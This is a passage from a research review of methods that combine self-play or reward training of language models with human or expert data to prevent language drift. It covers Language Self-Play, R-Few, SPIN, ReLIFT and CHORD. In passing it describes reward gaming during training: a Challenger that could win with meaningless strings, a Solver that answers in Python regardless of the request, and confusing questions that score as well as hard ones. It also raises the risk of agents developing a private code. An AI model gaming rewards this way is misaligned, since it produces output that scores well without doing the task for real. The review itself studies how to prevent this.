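| Human games, original rules | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4 games, original rules | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 games, cooperative rules | 11.0 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 10.5 |

Training on three hundred human games scored about as well as self-play from scratch, which had reached 4.9. Adding a little self-play after the human games then helped, as it did in the smaller games. All three scores fell in the third round, although the paper gives no margins of error and the fall after human games is tiny. No model was trained on the examples again during self-play, so we can't tell whether interleaving would have prevented the decline.

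Liao and colleagues present their results as evidence against the belief that agents need human data from the task to keep their language intelligible. The possible reasons they give are that ten rounds may be too few for the model to overfit to itself, that stronger models may resist drift better, and that a model trained on text from many people may behave more like a varied population than a single partner.

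The results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 is long out of date. Later studies have used newer models and many more updates, and several report that unguided self-play goes wrong. But they mostly train models to solve problems or follow instructions rather than to communicate with a partner.

### Self-play without training data

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one model plays two roles, Challenger and Solver. The Challenger writes an instruction, and the Solver writes several responses, which a separate reward model scores. The Solver is trained to raise the scores and the Challenger to lower them, so the instructions should become harder as the Solver improves.

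A KL penalty applies to both the Challenger and the Solver. The paper calls it pivotal because without it the Challenger could defeat the Solver by writing meaningless strings. Even with the penalty, the game degenerated into nonsense in some experiments, and with one reward model the Solver answered most requests in Python, whether or not code was useful. The researchers therefore had the starting model rate each exchange on seven criteria, including whether the user would understand the response, and added the rating to both players' rewards. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

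GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A copy of the starting model would win a third of these comparisons and tie or lose the rest.

| Training | Wins against the starting model (%) |
|---|---|
| Reward, with instructions from a dataset | 40.9 |
| Self-play | 40.1 |
| Self-play with quality rating | 40.6 |
| Dataset first, then self-play | 40.0 |
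| Dataset first, then self-play with quality rating | 43.1 |

Self-play without a dataset did about as well as ordinary reward training with one. Doing both, in that order, did best, but only with the quality rating. The combined method improved most on open-ended conversational instructions but did worse on a set of typical chatbot queries. Kuba and colleagues attribute the loss to the orderly style of the Challenger's instructions.

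Only this stage of training was "data-free". People's judgements still entered through the starting model's training and through the reward model, which learned from preference data that people had helped curate. The reward model stayed fixed, so the two roles had no adapting listener to develop a private code with. No people took part in the evaluation.

### Guiding self-play with 1 or 5 per cent of a dataset

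*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a little human data could make this kind of training more stable. Its method, R-Few, also has a Challenger and a Solver, but they are separate copies of one pretrained model, and the Solver answers questions in mathematics and other subjects. The human data is a random 1 or 5 per cent (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples) of WebInstruct, a set of 232,000 questions with answers mined from the web.

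The human examples enter the training at two points:

1. The Challenger sees between zero and five of them, drawn at random, before it writes a new question.
2. The Solver answers the new question eight times. If p is its success rate, the Challenger earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, less a penalty for repetition.
3. The Solver trains on questions of middling difficulty from both sources, and the human ones carry extra weight.

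The Challenger's reward is highest, at 1, when the Solver answers its question correctly half the time. It falls to 0.2 when the Solver is right 90% of the time and to 0 when the Solver is always right. New questions have no answer key, so the Solver's most common answer counts as correct. The reward doesn't require a question to make sense to a person. A confusing question that splits the Solver's answers evenly would earn as much as a hard one, so examples of real questions might help.

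Training uses human data throughout, but almost none of the training is supervised in the sense of the earlier experiments. The Solver learns from human questions through reward. Direct imitation of text is limited to a short warm-up that teaches the Challenger the required format. The schedule alternates five Challenger updates with ten Solver updates, because a single update hardly changes what the Solver can do. Both roles have a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01.

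The baselines differ mainly in the outside material they use. R-Zero uses the same kind of self-play without human examples, and Absolute Zero generates its own programming tasks, which a computer can check. SPICE draws its questions from a large collection of documents, while General-Reasoner trains on all of WebInstruct. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

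| Training | Outside material | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| Absolute Zero | Program checker | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| SPICE | Document collection | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With 5 per cent as many examples, the larger model slightly outscored General-Reasoner. The smaller model scored 3.6 points below General-Reasoner and also trailed SPICE, so a few examples were not always enough to match other methods. Yu and colleagues took the scores for SPICE and Absolute Zero from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the methods.

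The clearest evidence of drift is in the questions. In the first 50 updates, the diversity score of R-Zero's questions, measured from pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20. It rose later, but only as the questions became extremely long, and longer text contains more different word pairs even when it adds no new ideas. The questions also became harder, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to their length. R-Few's questions became harder too, but their length and diversity stayed steady.

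It is less certain that the human examples caused this. R-Few differs from R-Zero in its warm-up and its selection of questions as well as its data. Removing either the warm-up or the selection by difficulty lowered the larger model's mathematics score by 1.9 points. The paper does not report a version that keeps both and drops only the human examples. It does show that the subject of the examples matters, since data from one field tended to help most in that field. This agrees with the translation experiments, where captions protected the speaker's English better than encyclopedia articles did.

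Like the data-free study, this one concerns a model reasoning alone. The Challenger's questions are a kind of message, but the evaluation tested the Solver's answers on benchmarks, not whether people could understand the questions.

### When human data is the goal

Some methods called self-play have no task reward. In SPIN, a model learns to tell expert responses from those of its own previous version, and to write more like the expert. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, show that this is a form of imitation learning. If each round of SPIN found its ideal solution, the new probability of a response y would be

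p(new) ∝ p(old)^(1 − 1/β) × p(expert)^(1/β)

where β controls how far the model moves in a round. Suppose the expert writes "child" 80 per cent of the time and "kid" 20 per cent, while the model does the reverse. With β = 2, the model's probability of writing "child" rises from 20 per cent to 50, then 67, then 74, and approaches 80. It never passes 80, because at that point the two sets of responses look the same and there is nothing left to distinguish.

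In a communication game, reward sets the goal and human data limits how the agents reach it. In SPIN, the goal is to match the human or expert data. This should in theory keep the model close to its examples, but it also prevents the model from discovering a better way to play a game.

Li and colleagues tested their own variant of SPIN, using equal numbers of expert responses and responses from the model's previous version. Over six rounds, its benchmark scores rose and then levelled off after the third, as one would expect from imitation. For the 4-billion-parameter model, SPIN averaged 64.8 across four benchmarks after three rounds, compared with 64.9 for ordinary supervised learning and 66.7 for the variant. The proof that each round brings SPIN closer to the expert requires β to be at least 1, but the experiments with the variant set it to 0.001, so the theory explains the direction of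 training better than its speed. In these tests, the model again answered alone, mostly on multiple-choice questions.

### Imitating only what reward cannot teach

*Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also alternates supervised and reward updates, much like the block schedule, but for mathematics. It found that reward training worked best on questions a model could already answer some of the time. Supervised learning was better for questions the model always failed, since reward training has nothing to reinforce when every attempt is wrong. But supervised learning also made the model fail some questions it had previously answered correctly.

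Their method, ReLIFT, trains the model mainly on reward. When all the model's attempts at a question fail, ReLIFT puts the question in a buffer with a correct worked solution. Once the buffer holds enough for a batch, ReLIFT makes one supervised update on it. Supervised updates are therefore frequent early on and become less frequent as the model improves. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, although the researchers say people could supply them instead.

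The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 31.4 per cent before training.

| Training | Worked solutions | Accuracy (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 46,000 | 49.0 | 64 |
| Reward only | 0 | 46.9 | 320 |
| Supervised, then reward | 46,000 | 50.7 | 456 |
| Supervised, then reward | 8,640 | 50.8 | 508 |
| ReLIFT | 8,640 | 52.6 | 416 |

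Interleaving scored 1.8 points higher than supervised learning followed by learning from reward when both used the same number of solutions. Part of that gain may come from the choice of questions, because ReLIFT used solutions only for questions the model had failed. When the researchers filled the buffer with easier questions instead, accuracy fell and answers became longer.

The timing of supervised updates also mattered. One supervised update after every eight reward updates did worse than the adaptive schedule, even though the number of solutions was the same. With one after every reward update, training collapsed quickly. Ma and colleagues suspect that the two objectives conflict, an explanation Lu and colleagues also considered for the late collapse they saw when they summed the losses. If we count only the number of updates, alternating one-for-one corresponds to α = 1, a weight that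 kept English intact in one version of the translation game.

The paper also reports results for adding the two losses, but these results are hard to trust. The average answer lengths are identical to those for supervised learning on all six benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.

### Letting the expert's influence fade

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, examined the summed loss more closely. Their method, CHORD, uses

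L = (1 − μ) L(reward) + μ L(supervised)

and lowers μ during training. Reducing μ from 0.9 to 0.05, for example, would reduce the supervised weight α from 9 to about 0.05. Supervised learning followed by reward is the extreme case, in which μ drops from 1 to 0 in a single step.

Zhang and colleagues had a reason to avoid that sudden drop. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy on a mathematics test fell for the first few epochs (passes through the data), rose above its starting level, then slipped as the model overfitted. The second phase can therefore begin too early or too late. They also report that supervised learning followed by training on reward did not consistently beat training on reward alone, whereas Ma and colleagues found a clear benefit. The starting models may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues began with a model that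 already had a settled way of answering, quite unlike the expert's, so imitation had more to disrupt.

Gradually lowering μ gave better results than the two separate phases, but the model still took on the expert's long-winded style. CHORD therefore also multiplies each token's supervised loss by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model already gives to the expert's token. A token with p = 0.5 has the largest weight, 0.25, while one with p = 0.01 or p = 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01. As a result, the expert's most surprising choices have little effect on the model.

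That could be the wrong rule for repairing language drift. The speaker that wrote "punk" for "child" might now give "child" a probability of 0.01. The human caption then contains exactly the correction it needs, but the rule reduces the weight of that word to a twenty-fifth of the maximum. Because the rule protects a model's established habits from an expert, it would also protect a private code from human examples. This problem doesn't arise in the tasks that Zhang and colleagues chose, mathematics and single requests to use a software tool, because the model has no partner with which to form a code.

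The same difference makes it risky to copy the fading schedules. In mathematics, the correct answer stays the same however the model words its reasoning, so the expert's solutions can be removed once the model has learned the skill. In a communication game with a partner that is also learning, drift can begin as soon as the protection stops, as it did in the translation game, though a large model may drift more slowly.
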